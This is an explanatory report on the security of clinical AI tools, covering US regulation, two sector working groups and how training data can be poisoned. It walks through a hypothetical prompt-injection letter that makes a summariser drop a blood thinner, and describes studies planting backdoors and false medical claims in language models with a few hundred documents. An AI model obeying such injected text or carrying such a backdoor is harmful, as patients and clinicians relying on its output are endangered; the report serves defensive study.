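# Cybersecurity for clinical AI: the threats, the working groups, and how assurance differs from hospital IT security

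## What is a clinical AI tool, and what does hospital IT security already check?

A clinical AI tool is software that uses a learned model to inform, document or carry out patient care. A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from patterns in example data, called training data, rather than from rules written by a programmer. Cybersecurity for clinical AI protects these tools from people who want them to fail, leak information or mislead. Much of it is ordinary computer security, since the tools run on servers, require logins and handle patient records. Ordinary security is not enough, however, because a model can give a harmful answer even when every computer around it works as designed.

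### Four example tools

An image classifier takes a medical image and returns a label or a score. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* (Aldosari, 2026) describes IDx-DR, an autonomous system that detects diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Developers typically fit a classifier to images that specialists have graded. In the clinic, a camera takes a new photograph, the software returns a result, and a clinician decides on a referral. A lung cancer system that Aldosari also describes uses a patient's earlier CT scans along with the current one, so it also takes input from the image archive.

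A sepsis prediction model estimates the chance that a hospital patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, list deterioration, complications and death among the events that similar models forecast from health records, laboratory results and physiological signals. The sepsis model is trained on past admissions, with a record of which patients became septic. In use, it automatically receives a running feed of vital signs, blood results and chart entries, and produces a score. An alert appears on a nurse's screen when the score crosses a threshold, which someone with permission can change.

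Language models draft and summarise notes. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) describes two such uses in a proposed regulation, *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025). One is condensing a complicated patient's record into a summary. The other is the "ambient scribe", which transcribes a consultation through a microphone and produces a note for the clinician to edit. Often one company trains a general model on a vast body of text and another adapts it for clinics, and the hospital may see neither company's training data. When the model is used, it receives the vendor's standing instructions, the clinician's request and the text of the record, which was written by many people, some of them outside the hospital.

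An agent is an AI system, here a language model, that takes actions through software tools. In the electronic health record, it might look up results, draft an order or send a message. Baydili and colleagues describe systems that keep track of a task, choose tools and work through several steps. They argue that these systems need limited permissions, an audit trail, a way to recover from errors and a point at which a human takes over. A clinician normally reviews the output of the other three tools before it affects the patient, but an agent with permission to write may change the record before anyone checks.

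Three groups of people can reach these paths: outsiders, who have no account on the hospital's systems; insiders, who have one; and suppliers, who build, host or update the tool.

| Tool | Outsider | Insider | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | Public image collections that developers train on; scans that arrive from other clinics | The image archive; labels on locally collected training images | Training set, model file, updates, scanner software |
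| Sepsis model | Little direct access, apart from results that an outside laboratory sends | Chart entries; the alert threshold; local training data | Training set, model file, updates, the software behind the data feed |
| Language model for notes | Public text in the training data; referral letters; patient messages; speech in the consulting room | Notes, templates and requests to the model | General model, adaptation data, standing instructions, hosting |
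| Agent | The same as for the language model, plus any outside page or message that the agent opens | The same, plus the agent's permissions | The same, plus the connections to other software |

Very little in the outsider's column involves breaking into hospital systems. Letters, scans and patient messages arrive through channels that a hospital keeps open because it needs them to treat patients.

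### The usual checks

Security staff judge a system by its confidentiality, integrity and availability. The main US regulation on the subject, the Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), uses the same three properties. Its current text is in *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information* on eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Information is confidential if no unauthorised person or process can obtain it, so a thief who copies patient files breaches confidentiality. It has integrity if nobody has altered or destroyed it without authorisation, so someone who breaks in and deletes an allergy from a chart breaches integrity. It is available if an authorised person can reach and use it on demand, which ransomware prevents by locking files until the victim pays.

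Hospitals protect these properties with familiar checks. An asset inventory lists the devices and programs in use, so that staff know what they have to protect. A risk analysis identifies what could go wrong with each, how likely it is and how much harm it would do. Access control limits who can log in and what they can reach. Patching installs the makers' fixes for known flaws. In a penetration test, specialists attack the hospital's systems with its permission to find a way in before a criminal does. Backups let staff restore what an attacker or a power failure destroys. In a supplier review, the hospital checks whether the companies that handle its data protect it as well as the hospital must.

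The Security Rule turns some of these into law. According to HHS's *Summary of the HIPAA Security Rule*, it binds health plans, clearinghouses, providers that exchange certain transactions electronically, and their "business associates", the contractors that handle patient data for them. A company that hosts an AI scribe for a hospital would usually be a business associate. The rule protects electronic protected health information (ePHI), which is identifiable patient data in electronic form. When choosing security measures, a hospital may weigh its size, its technical capabilities, the cost of a measure and the likelihood of harm. Some measures are "required". Others, including encryption, are "addressable", which means the hospital must adopt them where they are reasonable and appropriate. Where one is not, the hospital must document why and use an equivalent alternative if a reasonable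 one exists.

### The proposed revision of the Security Rule

HHS published a proposal in January 2025 that would remove most of this latitude. Nearly every measure would become required, and many would acquire a deadline. HHS sets out the changes in a fact sheet, and against the rule in force they look like this:

| Check | Rule in force | Proposed revision |
|---|---|---|
| Asset inventory | No mention by name | Written inventory and a map of how ePHI moves, with an update at least every 12 months |
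| Risk analysis | Required: "accurate and thorough" | Written, with a risk level for each threat and vulnerability |
| Access control | Required: a unique identity for each user | Multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), with limited exceptions |
| Patching | No mention by name | Prompt fixes for critical and high risks |
| Penetration testing | No mention by name; a "periodic technical and nontechnical evaluation" | A test every 12 months and a vulnerability scan every six |
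| Backup | Required: retrievable exact copies and a recovery plan | Written procedures to restore certain systems and data within 72 hours |
| Supplier review | Required: a written contract with "satisfactory assurances" | An expert's written analysis and a certification every 12 months |

The gaps in the middle column are smaller in practice than they look. HHS regards an inventory as a baseline expectation of any risk analysis, and a hospital that never patched its servers would struggle to call its security measures sufficient. But the current rule does not set how often a hospital should test its defences.

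The requirements in the right-hand column may never become law. HHS estimated that the rule would cost about $9 billion in the first year and about $6 billion in each of the next four, and that it would pay for itself if breaches affected 7 to 16 percent fewer people. More than 100 hospital systems, provider organisations and associations urged HHS in December 2025 to withdraw the proposal, according to TechTarget's *OCR director defends HIPAA updates*. Paula Stannard, who directs the HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR), which enforces the rule, later told an industry conference that her office was still working through 4,700 comments and had not decided which changes to finalise, if any.

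In July 2026, the projected date for the Security Rule revision moved from May 2026 to July 2027, and the federal regulatory agenda now lists it as a "long-term action", according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) notes that the new date is a projection and is not binding. A final HIPAA rule issued in November 2026 amends the separate Privacy Rule, although some people described it as a security update. The Security Rule was unchanged and its revision remained pending, as National Law Review's *United States Department of Health and Human Services Finalizes Major HIPAA Privacy* (2026) explains.

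Congress may act first, and National Law Review's *Congressional Action on Health Care Cybersecurity* describes two bills. The Senate passed the Health Care Cybersecurity and Resiliency Act unanimously on 1 October 2026 and sent it to the House. The Health Infrastructure Security and Accountability Act, which two senators reintroduced in September, would go further by requiring HHS to set minimum security standards, with independent audits every year. For now, a hospital that buys an AI tool is subject to a rule from 2003, amended in 2009 and 2013.

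Even if adopted in full, the revision would add little specific to AI. OCR asked for comments on AI but proposed no new protections for patient data in AI systems, as the law firm McGuireWoods observed. HHS holds that the rule is technology-neutral and already applies. Patient data in a training set or prediction model is protected when a hospital holds it for its covered functions. A hospital that wants to use an AI tool must include it in its risk analysis and consider, among other things, the type and amount of ePHI the tool accesses, who receives the data and who receives the output. Under the revision, AI software that handles patient data or was trained on it would also belong in the written inventory. These demands are sensible, but the factors HHS names all concern who can see what information, and they don't include whether the output is correct or whether someone could deliberately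 make it incorrect.

### Three meanings of "AI cybersecurity"

In the same passage, HHS discusses three subjects that need separating, though people call all of them AI cybersecurity. It warns that criminals use generative AI for phishing (fraudulent messages that trick staff into giving up passwords or money), expects that hospitals will need AI to defend themselves, and notes that generative tools have reproduced names and personal details from their training data.

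AI-assisted attack is the use of AI to find or exploit weaknesses in any computer system, including one with no AI in it. Phishing with a chatbot's help is an example. AI may make attacks more frequent and more effective, but the countermeasures are still mostly the usual checks, because a stolen password gives the same access however the phishing email was written. AI-assisted defence is the use of AI to protect systems, for instance a program that flags a login at an odd hour from an unfamiliar place. Security of AI means protecting an AI tool itself from attack, which includes preventing leaks of its training data.

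A hospital can spend heavily on AI-assisted defence without making its AI scribe or sepsis model any less exposed to attack. The categories can also combine, since an attacker can use one AI system to prepare an attack on another. The distinction still matters to buyers, because a vendor offering "AI security" could be selling a product that monitors the network but never examines a clinical model.

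### A wrong answer on a secure network

A hypothetical cardiology clinic uses a language model to summarise incoming referrals. Every server has the latest patches and every login is valid. A referral letter arrives from an outside practice by the normal route, and a clerk files it. Along with the patient's history, the letter contains a passage that somebody wrote for the software, an attack called prompt injection. The model treats the passage as an instruction and produces a fluent summary that omits the patient's blood thinner. The cardiologist, short of time, plans a procedure from the summary.

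The usual checks find nothing wrong. The summariser is in the inventory. Access control worked, because the clerk was allowed to file the letter and the software was allowed to open it. Patching does not help, because the weakness lies in how language models handle text, not in a coding error for which the maker has a fix. A penetration tester looks for a way into the network, which this attacker did not need. The backup contains the letter, including the hostile passage.

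The case also doesn't fit neatly under the rule's definitions. No unauthorised person saw any data, and the system stayed up all day. The rule defines integrity, which seems the closest heading, as freedom from unauthorised alteration, and the letter in the record is exactly the one the practice sent. The definition of malicious software doesn't cover a paragraph of English, because it is limited to software, "for example, a virus".

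The rule can fairly be read more broadly than this. Its definition of a security incident includes interference with the operations of an information system, and it requires hospitals to protect ePHI against any reasonably anticipated threat to its security or integrity. Once staff file the false summary, the chart contains an error that an attacker put there. On this reading, a careful risk analysis should list hostile letters among the threats. But the rule contains no guidance on how to test for them, and a hospital could do all seven of the usual checks well without finding out what its summariser does with a hostile letter.

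### Threat models

Before a hospital can test for an attack, it has to specify which attack. A threat model is a structured description of who might attack a system, what access they would have, what they would be trying to achieve and what effect the attack would have. For AI tools, it helps to specify three things about the attacker.

The attacker's goal might be to cause a wrong answer about one patient, reduce the model's overall accuracy, learn about patients in the training data, copy the model, or make an agent take an action it should not. Access means what the attacker can reach: the training data, the inputs, the outputs or the model file. Knowledge is what the attacker understands about the model. Researchers call an attack "white-box" if the attacker knows the model's internal workings and "black-box" if the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Many real attackers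 would know less than that.

In the cardiology case, the attacker's goal is a misleading summary, their access is the ability to send a letter, and their knowledge may be no more than a guess that the clinic uses a language model. A dishonest engineer at the company that makes an image classifier can reach the training set and knows the model in detail. The clinic might reduce the first danger by having someone check the summary against the letter, but that check would not address the engineer's tampering, which happened before the hospital bought the product. If a nurse with a grudge raises the alert threshold on the sepsis model, access control and audit logs are the right tools, and the hospital already has them.

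Threat models also affect how much a published attack should worry anyone. Suppose researchers fool a classifier nearly every time, but they have the model file and can change every pixel of the image. This is good evidence of what the dishonest engineer could do, but much weaker evidence of what an outsider could do if they can only send the hospital a scan and never see the result.

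## Which working groups deal with health AI cybersecurity, and what does each do?

Few hospitals have the staff to write a threat model for every AI tool they buy, let alone test each tool against it. Two US groups are writing guidance for the whole sector. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit that clinicians founded to promote responsible use of AI, announced its Health AI Cybersecurity Work Group in August 2026. The Health Sector Coordinating Council (HSCC), an industry council that advises the federal government, has had an AI Cybersecurity Task Group since October 2024. Despite the similar names, CHAI's group deals mainly with AI-assisted attacks, while most of the HSCC group's work is on the security of AI.

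### CHAI's work group

The Coalition for Health AI (2026) announced the group on 12 August. It has nearly 100 members and a leadership council of 14. The members come from health systems, insurers and technology companies and meet every two weeks. By the end of 2026 they are due to produce a defensive playbook, an offensive playbook and a tool for assessing the cyber risk from frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day. They were still working on these when the trade site DHI interviewed two people involved for *CHAI launches work group to write healthcare cybersecurity playbooks* (2026), published on 8 September, and none seems to have appeared by early October.

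The group was formed in response to two models from the AI company Anthropic. The first, Claude Mythos, can find security flaws in software and turn them into working attacks on its own, as Healthcare Dive (2026) explains. Anthropic initially gave Mythos only to selected firms, so that they could repair flaws in important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. It then released a public variant, Fable, on 9 June 2026. *Health systems push to be 'at the table' on Anthropic's Mythos*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the chief digital officer of Baptist Health South Florida noted that health care seemed to be absent from the list of partners. He argued that hospitals are unusually exposed because they depend on other companies' software and on old systems, and cannot easily take clinical systems offline to update them. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, told DHI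 that hospital security chiefs had pressed for an effort specific to health care.

CHAI's stated mission follows from this history. Its recruitment page, *CHAI Cybersecurity Workgroup*, warns that frontier models cut the time an attack takes from days to minutes and let criminals steal patient data and spread ransomware on an industrial scale. CHAI also wants security teams to use the same models for defence. Anderson gives the example of an agent that responds within milliseconds when an attacker breaks in. Neither the page nor the August announcement mentions data poisoning, prompt injection or any other way of making a clinical model give a wrong answer.

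The subjects do overlap, because an agent like the one Anderson describes would need broad permissions on the hospital's network, and anyone who misled it would gain a great deal. The group may well take this up. CHAI may also have picked the more urgent problem. But judging by the descriptions so far, these playbooks are unlikely to be much help to a clinic worried about hostile referral letters.

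Those descriptions give little detail. According to DHI, one playbook will help security chiefs use AI tools in their operations and another will advise them where to concentrate their defences. The offensive playbook is probably about penetration testing and similar work, though CHAI did not explain it in its announcement. The governance playbooks that the Coalition for Health AI (2026) released in May 2026 are a separate project, which CHAI finished before it announced the cybersecurity group.

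CHAI describes the coming playbooks as the sector's first practical, peer-written guidance on frontier models and cyber risk, which is true only on a narrow reading. Health-ISAC, a membership body through which health organisations share threat warnings, had published a white paper on frontier AI and vendor risk on 14 July. HSCC had also released two guides on AI security by then, although neither is mainly about attackers' use of frontier models.

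### HSCC's task group

HSCC's Cybersecurity Working Group, the parent of its AI task group, had 473 private organisations and 23 government bodies as members in mid-2026, according to the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Q2 2026 Report* (2026). A little under half of the members provide direct patient care. The rest include insurers, laboratories, drug companies and device makers. The AI task group began with 115 organisations. HSCC's *Q1 2026 Report* (2026) lists the task group's two industry leads, from Essentia Health, a hospital system, and CareFirst, an insurer, and its government lead, from ASPR, the part of HHS that coordinates the department's work on protecting the health sector.

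In February 2023 an earlier HSCC team, which an official of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) helped to lead, published a white paper on AI security. Greg Garcia, HSCC's executive director, introduced it in *New HSCC CWG Publication; Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Considerations* (2023), warning that too many organisations were adopting AI without knowing how it could be attacked. He named evasion, data poisoning and the copying of models among the dangers. The paper, *Artificial Intelligence & Machine Learning (HIC-AIM)* (2023), covers nine concerns, most of them about management and quality, such as unclear accountability or poor source data. Only two are attacks on models. One is data poisoning, and the other combines model inversion, inference and extraction, in which an attacker uses a model's answers to learn about its training data or to copy it. These two take up about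 seven of the 26 pages on the concerns.

Few people seem to have read the AI paper. HSCC's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) counts 704 views and downloads of it, compared with 131,400 for the council's general manual of security practices.

The 2024 task group had a larger job and divided the subject into five workstreams. HSCC described them in *Artificial Intelligence 2026 Guidance Previews* (2025), which it published in November 2025 along with a schedule for releasing the guidance documents one after another from January to the end of March 2026.

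| Workstream | Subject | Published by early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Education and enablement | Shared terms and training | A list of ten terms (November 2025) and a glossary (15 April 2026) |
| Third-party risk and supply chain | AI that hospitals buy, and the suppliers behind each vendor | A guide (15 April 2026) |
| Governance | Who in an organisation decides about AI and answers for its security | A guide (1 June 2026) |
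| Cyber operations and defence | Preparing for, detecting and recovering from attacks on AI systems | No sign of the three planned playbooks |
| Secure by design | Building security into medical devices that contain AI | No sign of the planned guidance |

HSCC released the third-party guide and the glossary together. In its announcement, *Health Sector Publishes Guide for Third-Party A.I. Cybersecurity* (2026), the council argued that hospitals often have incomplete lists of their vendors and cannot see the subcontractors and open-source models behind an AI product. The guide is meant to help hospitals identify them. The glossary is useful because vendors and hospitals may define the same term differently. For example, a contract may require a vendor to report any "AI incident". If the vendor takes that to mean a stolen database, while the hospital takes it to include a manipulated summary,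 the hospital may never hear about the manipulated summary.

The governance guide is the longest document so far, at 87 pages according to TechTarget's *New HSCC guidance confronts AI cyber risk, champions governance*. It covers everything from ordinary prediction models to language models and agents. In its press release, *Health Sector Publishes Framework A.I. Cybersecurity Governance* (2026), HSCC said the guide targets data poisoning, model drift and adversarial attacks. Drift is the loss of performance as patients, equipment or practice become less like the training data, and it can happen without an attacker.

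HSCC's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026) suggests that a hospital with fewer than 200 beds give the work to an existing committee, such as the one for patient safety, and that a hospital with 500 beds or more have a dedicated AI committee that reports to the board. This is sensible, since a rural hospital with two AI tools would gain little from a new committee with the same members.

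### The missing playbooks

None of the main guides met the March deadline. The third-party guide was about two weeks late and the governance guide two months late, which is normal for documents written by committees. The operations playbooks have been delayed much longer. In its first-quarter report, HSCC expected to publish them in May or June. In its next report, it moved that date to August and expected to publish the secure-by-design guidance in the second half of the year.

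Neither seems to have come out. In October, ASPR's *Cyber Safety Is Patient Safety* (2026) credited HSCC with two AI guides for the year, the ones on third-party risk and governance. The blog post may not list everything, but ASPR works closely with the council and was promoting its AI guidance, so it would probably have mentioned a third guide. The plan for the playbooks may have changed too. In November 2025 HSCC named three: one on resilience and recovery, one on threats to clinical workflows and one on running security for AI systems. In the mid-2026 report, the schedule lists a single playbook, but the chairman promises two publications in the foreword.

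HSCC's reports give no reason for the delay. Contributors gave up personal time to write the governance guide, and the council had other matters to handle. In 2025 the federal government ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, a forum where agencies and industry groups worked together, and cut back its main cybersecurity agency. Early in 2026 a cyberattack on Stryker, a large maker of medical devices, occupied the working group. Garcia will retire on 31 December 2026, so his successor may inherit any unfinished work.

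The late documents deal most directly with attacks on models. HSCC planned for the operations playbooks to cover poisoned models and corrupted data, how to contain and restore a compromised model, and how to keep backup copies that staff can verify. The secure-by-design guidance was to cover how device makers can guard against poisoning and manipulation of a model. For now, hospitals have HSCC's advice on buying and governing AI, but its advice on responding to attacks is limited to a short chapter and a template in the governance guide.

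### How the groups compare

| | CHAI work group | HSCC task group |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | AI-assisted attack and AI-assisted defence | Security of AI |
| Membership | Nearly 100 people, who join through CHAI | 115 organisations at the start |
| Published so far | Nothing | Two guides, a glossary and a list of terms |
| Still to come | Two or more playbooks and a risk assessment tool | Operations playbooks and secure-by-design guidance |
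| Government role | None announced | A lead from HHS |
| Legal force | None | None |

HSCC describes itself as "government-recognized", and the status has some practical value. In the second quarter of 2026, intelligence officials gave the working group's executive committee a classified briefing on the "Typhoon" hacking campaign, which a single hospital would be unlikely to get. Recognition does not let the council issue rules, inspect anyone or impose fines.

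Several people and organisations belong to both efforts. James Case, the security chief of Baptist Health in north-east Florida, sits on CHAI's council and on the executive committee of HSCC's working group. Health-ISAC's security chief is on CHAI's council, and its president is a non-voting liaison to HSCC's committee. These connections should make it easier to avoid contradictory advice, but a hospital could still end the year having to choose between two sets of playbooks and two ways of scoring the same risk.

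### Who is writing the guidance?

Ten of the 14 people on CHAI's leadership council are listed as heads of security, mostly at hospital systems. Two more hold senior technology posts, and the other two are the chief executive of a risk management company and a board member of a standards institute. None of the 14 has a title in clinical care or machine learning.

Council members may know more than their job titles suggest, and the rest of the group may include doctors, nurses and data scientists, since CHAI's announcement names only the council. Choosing security chiefs also fits CHAI's stated mission, because they already deal with ransomware and stolen passwords, and faster versions of those attacks are still their job. Any gap in clinical or data science expertise would matter if CHAI, or hospitals that read its playbooks, extended the work to clinical models.

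Clinicians would know which wrong answers are dangerous. To a programmer, leaving a childhood tonsillectomy out of a patient's summary is the same kind of error as leaving out a blood thinner, but only the second is likely to kill a patient who is about to have an operation. Clinicians also know how staff use a tool in practice. If nurses already ignore half of the sepsis alerts, an attacker who suppresses a few may go unnoticed for weeks. Someone also has to decide how a ward will work while a suspect model is switched off, which is hard to do well without people who have worked on a ward.

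Machine-learning specialists would know how models fail and what anyone can prove about them. They could judge whether retraining is likely to remove a backdoor, or whether a fall in accuracy looks like tampering or drift. They would also know which requests to vendors are realistic. If a hospital wanted a vendor to certify that its language model is immune to prompt injection, a specialist would explain that no vendor can honestly do so and suggest asking for test results instead.

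HSCC's governance guide tells hospitals to include clinicians with "appropriate authority (not merely advisory input)" in decisions that affect clinical care. TechTarget notes that the council also wants physicians and patient advocates on the committee that oversees AI security. The reasoning applies equally to the groups that advise hospitals, including HSCC. Of the ten people it names as the guide's main authors, two work for hospitals or health systems.

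### Vendors on both sides of the table

Most of the other authors come from companies, including Google, Philips and the medical device maker BD. Three of the 14 members of CHAI's council represent vendors: Abridge, which sells an AI scribe; Rubrik, which sells data backup and security; and Censinet, which sells health care risk management software. Censinet's founder and chief executive, Ed Gaudet, sits on CHAI's council and was one of three co-leads of HSCC's governance guide, alongside people from Google and McLaren Health.

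There is a good case for including vendors because they know how a product works, what records exist about its training data, and which safeguards would take a week to add or a year. Hospitals often have none of this information. If they alone decided what evidence to demand, they might ask for things that no vendor can produce and miss things that every vendor already has. HSCC has a precedent in medical devices, the *Medical Technology and Health IT Joint Security Plan v2* (2024), which a range of stakeholders drafted through the council. It covers how suppliers should build security into a product and communicate with customers throughout the product's life.

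The worry is that vendors also have a commercial interest in what the guidance contains. A company that sells risk management software benefits when a sector body tells every hospital to keep an AI inventory, send out questionnaires and monitor suppliers continuously. A company that sells an AI scribe may prefer a standard it can meet with paperwork to one that requires independent attacks on its product. These interests could shape the guidance even if everyone acts in good faith, because people tend to recommend what they know, and vendors know their own products best. Anderson told DHI that he imagines future security products being based on the group's best practices. If he is right, members with products to sell will have seen the specification early.

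HSCC has a partial safeguard, since the 50 companies it classes as advisers cannot vote. But device makers are full members of the working group, and its chairman is the security chief of one of them, Abbott. Most of what HSCC recommends about inventories and suppliers would be good advice whoever wrote it. The guidance deserves closer scrutiny where it requires little of vendors, or where the natural way to comply is to buy something. Both groups could make that scrutiny easier by publishing their authors' financial interests and inviting outside comment on drafts.

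### What can a sector group do that one hospital cannot?

A sector group can compare incidents from different organizations. Suppose a language model leaves a drug out of a referral summary at one clinic. The staff correct it and assume the software made an ordinary mistake. If eight clinics report the same omission in the same month, all after letters with the same odd paragraph, it looks like an attack. Sector groups already do something similar for conventional incidents. After the attack on Stryker, HHS coordinated information-sharing sessions between the company and the industry, and HSCC helped assess the damage. In findings on weaknesses in the sector's incident response, Health-ISAC described joint exercises, structured post-incident reports and timely information sharing as critical to resilience. Sharing AI incidents would be harder because the evidence may be a patient's letter,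 and someone would have to remove identifying details first. Hospitals may also hesitate to report an error that a patient could sue over.

Hospitals can also bargain more easily as a group. A vendor that refuses one hospital's request for evidence about its training data loses at most one sale. If several hundred customers ask the same question in the same words, the vendor risks losing many more sales by refusing, and answering takes less work because one answer serves them all. HSCC's third-party guide is a step toward this kind of shared request.

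The third advantage is shared tests. Testing whether a summariser follows hostile instructions in a letter takes clinical, machine-learning and security skills, because someone has to write realistic letters, decide what a correct summary would contain and check the results. Few hospitals could assemble that team, but a sector group could do the work once and let members compare products on the same letters. It would have to keep some letters secret, or vendors could adjust their products to pass. Each hospital would still need to run the test on its own set-up, since a vendor's standing instructions and a hospital's templates can change how the same model behaves.

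The existing sector groups have taken on only part of this work. Neither has named a shared set of attack tests or a database of AI incidents as an output, and both have mainly promised documents. HSCC's chairman, Chris Tyberg, admits in the annual report for 2025 that most of the council's publications are PDFs, which are free but hard to use in automated ways. Members held a mock investors' contest that November to find better ideas.

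Hospitals dealt with 6 percent of the cyber risks they had identified in the first quarter of 2026, down from 23 percent a year earlier, according to figures from the security company Fortified Health Security that Healthcare Dive reported. The company sells help with this problem, so the numbers need some caution. If they are even roughly right, many hospitals already know about far more weaknesses than they can fix, and another playbook will mostly add to their backlog. Anderson told DHI that the project would be a failure if it addressed only experts at rich hospitals. Randy Arvay, the security chief of Duke Health and a member of CHAI's council, said that the group does not want to recommend huge spending. The playbooks are not out yet, so it is too early to tell whether they meet these aims.

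All of this guidance is voluntary. HSCC uses the word "must" for its baseline requirements, but the governance guide contains a disclaimer that nobody is required to use it, and "must" only takes effect when an organisation adopts the requirement as its own policy. A vendor can ignore both groups unless a hospital writes the requirements into its contract, and HSCC supplies sample wording for this. A large hospital system may well get that wording accepted, but a rural hospital buying one AI scribe will probably have to sign the vendor's standard terms.

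## How can training data be tampered with, and how little does it take?

Data poisoning is tampering with the data a model learns from in order to change its later behaviour. In laboratory experiments, a few hundred altered examples have been enough to plant some kinds of behaviour in a language model, though much of that work used models with no medical role. A hospital that signs a vendor's standard terms gets the model as it is, including anything the model learned from bad data before the sale.

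### Who can write to the data?

Pretraining is a language model's general training, mostly on text from the public web. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to a job, such as summarising notes, using a much smaller set of examples. A hospital may also retrain an image classifier on its own scans.

Outsiders can tamper with pretraining text because anyone can publish on the web. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text. That would be about 0.27 percent of Dolma, a common training dataset. Fine-tuning data is harder for outsiders to tamper with, but developers often get it from contractors, which an attacker could infiltrate.

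Most of the people with access to training data inside a hospital have routine jobs. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) lists radiology technicians, pathology staff, data analysts, research coordinators and the people who document care. All of them can add or change records that may later train a model, without needing to see the model's code. The paper also describes a hypothetical attack in which a group of fake patients tell scripted stories to doctors with AI scribes, so that false histories enter the record as genuine. Abtahi and colleagues know of no precedent for this and rate their confidence in the scenario as low.

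*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* explains that training a large model is expensive, so researchers tend to share finished models, and clinical teams often build on them. If someone has tampered with a shared model, suppliers may unknowingly pass the fault on in every product built from it.

### How a few examples change what a model learns

During training, a program shows the model an example, compares the model's answer with the label, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the error a little smaller. Over many repetitions, the model learns whatever patterns reduce its errors, whether or not they make medical sense.

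Suppose an insider slips 250 chest X-rays into a training set. All of them show pneumonia, but each is labeled "normal" and has the same small mark in one corner. The model can reduce its errors on these images by learning that the mark means "normal". It still learns what pneumonia looks like from the rest of the images, but because none of them has the mark, even a million more ordinary X-rays would not contradict that association.

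Poisoning can plant a backdoor in a model, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. It can also make the model worse at everything, for instance if someone mislabels images at random. Or it can harm one patient group, if the false labels are all on images from, say, older women. Abtahi and colleagues point out that these errors could look like health disparities that doctors already know about, so staff might not suspect an attack.

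Ordinary accuracy tests detect general degradation well but are poor at detecting targeted attacks. In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 pneumonia cases, 50 belong to the group the attacker targeted. A clean model finds 900 of the 1,000, including 45 of the 50. A poisoned model finds only 25 of the 50 but matches the clean model on everyone else. The detection rate in the targeted group falls from 90 to 50 percent, but the overall rate falls only from 90 to 88 percent, which a tester could easily attribute to chance. Separate results for each group would expose the problem if the tester thought to check the right group.

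Checking the score for each group would not reveal a backdoor, because no image in the test set carries the mark that triggers it. The poisoned model still scores 90 percent overall and in every group, and a larger test set of the same kind would give the same score.

### False medical claims in web data

Some poisoning works without a trigger, because the attacker wants the model to learn the false claim itself. Alber and colleagues tested this in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. They planted false medical information in a popular training dataset, and even a small amount produced models that could endanger patients, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site. The attack was a simulation using the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text, according to NYU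 Langone, the hospital system behind the research. The team used AI to generate the misinformation, which included a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

In one study, misinformation made up as little as 0.001 percent of the training data. For the whole Pile, that would be about eight megabytes of text, which a language model could easily write. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review that describes the study, reports that harmful answers rose by 4.8 percent. This effect is modest and far short of control over the model, but it is worrying in a tool that answers thousands of medical questions a day, particularly because the standard medical benchmarks did not detect the poisoned models. These benchmarks test general medical knowledge, so a model can be wrong about a few topics without losing many marks.

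To catch the harmful answers, the team built a checker that compares a model's output with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships, such as those between drugs and diseases. It caught 91.9 percent of the malicious content in a simulation. The review also gives the checker's F1 score as 85.7 percent. This score combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of alarms that are correct, so the two figures together imply that about one alarm in five was false.

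### The 250-document study

Alber and colleagues measured their poison as a share of the training data. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, asked whether that share is the right measure. They trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Bigger models normally get more training text, and in the main experiment the largest had more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

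The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, with the aim of producing a model that writes normally until the trigger appears and then writes nonsense. They measured success by perplexity, roughly how improbable a piece of text looks, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a working backdoor.

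The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents had about the same effect on a 600-million-parameter model, where they made up 0.0035 percent of the training text, as on the largest model, where they made up 0.00016 percent.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. In one experiment the backdoor made GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, answer English questions in German. The attack succeeded more than 80 percent of the time once the training set contained between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether there were 1,000 examples in all or 100,000. Souly and colleagues fitted an equation to these results:

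success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^b)

Here n is the size of the dataset and b is the number of poisoned examples. The equation implies that, for any given success rate, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples requires only about five more poisoned ones. According to the paper, other equations could fit the same data, so the exact figure matters less than how small it is.

They also ran eight standard tests on a model with a language-switching backdoor. No score moved by more than one percentage point.

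The study has important limits. The planted behaviours were simple, none was medical, and the largest model was small by current standards. The number of documents needed is not fixed either. When the researchers changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning rate, which controls how strongly each example adjusts the model, the number of poisoned examples needed ranged from 20 to 90. The researchers also did not show that a backdoor from pretraining would survive everything a developer does before release. When they simulated the training that follows pretraining, 50 to 100 corrective examples greatly weakened the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a similar exercise almost removed a backdoor from another model.

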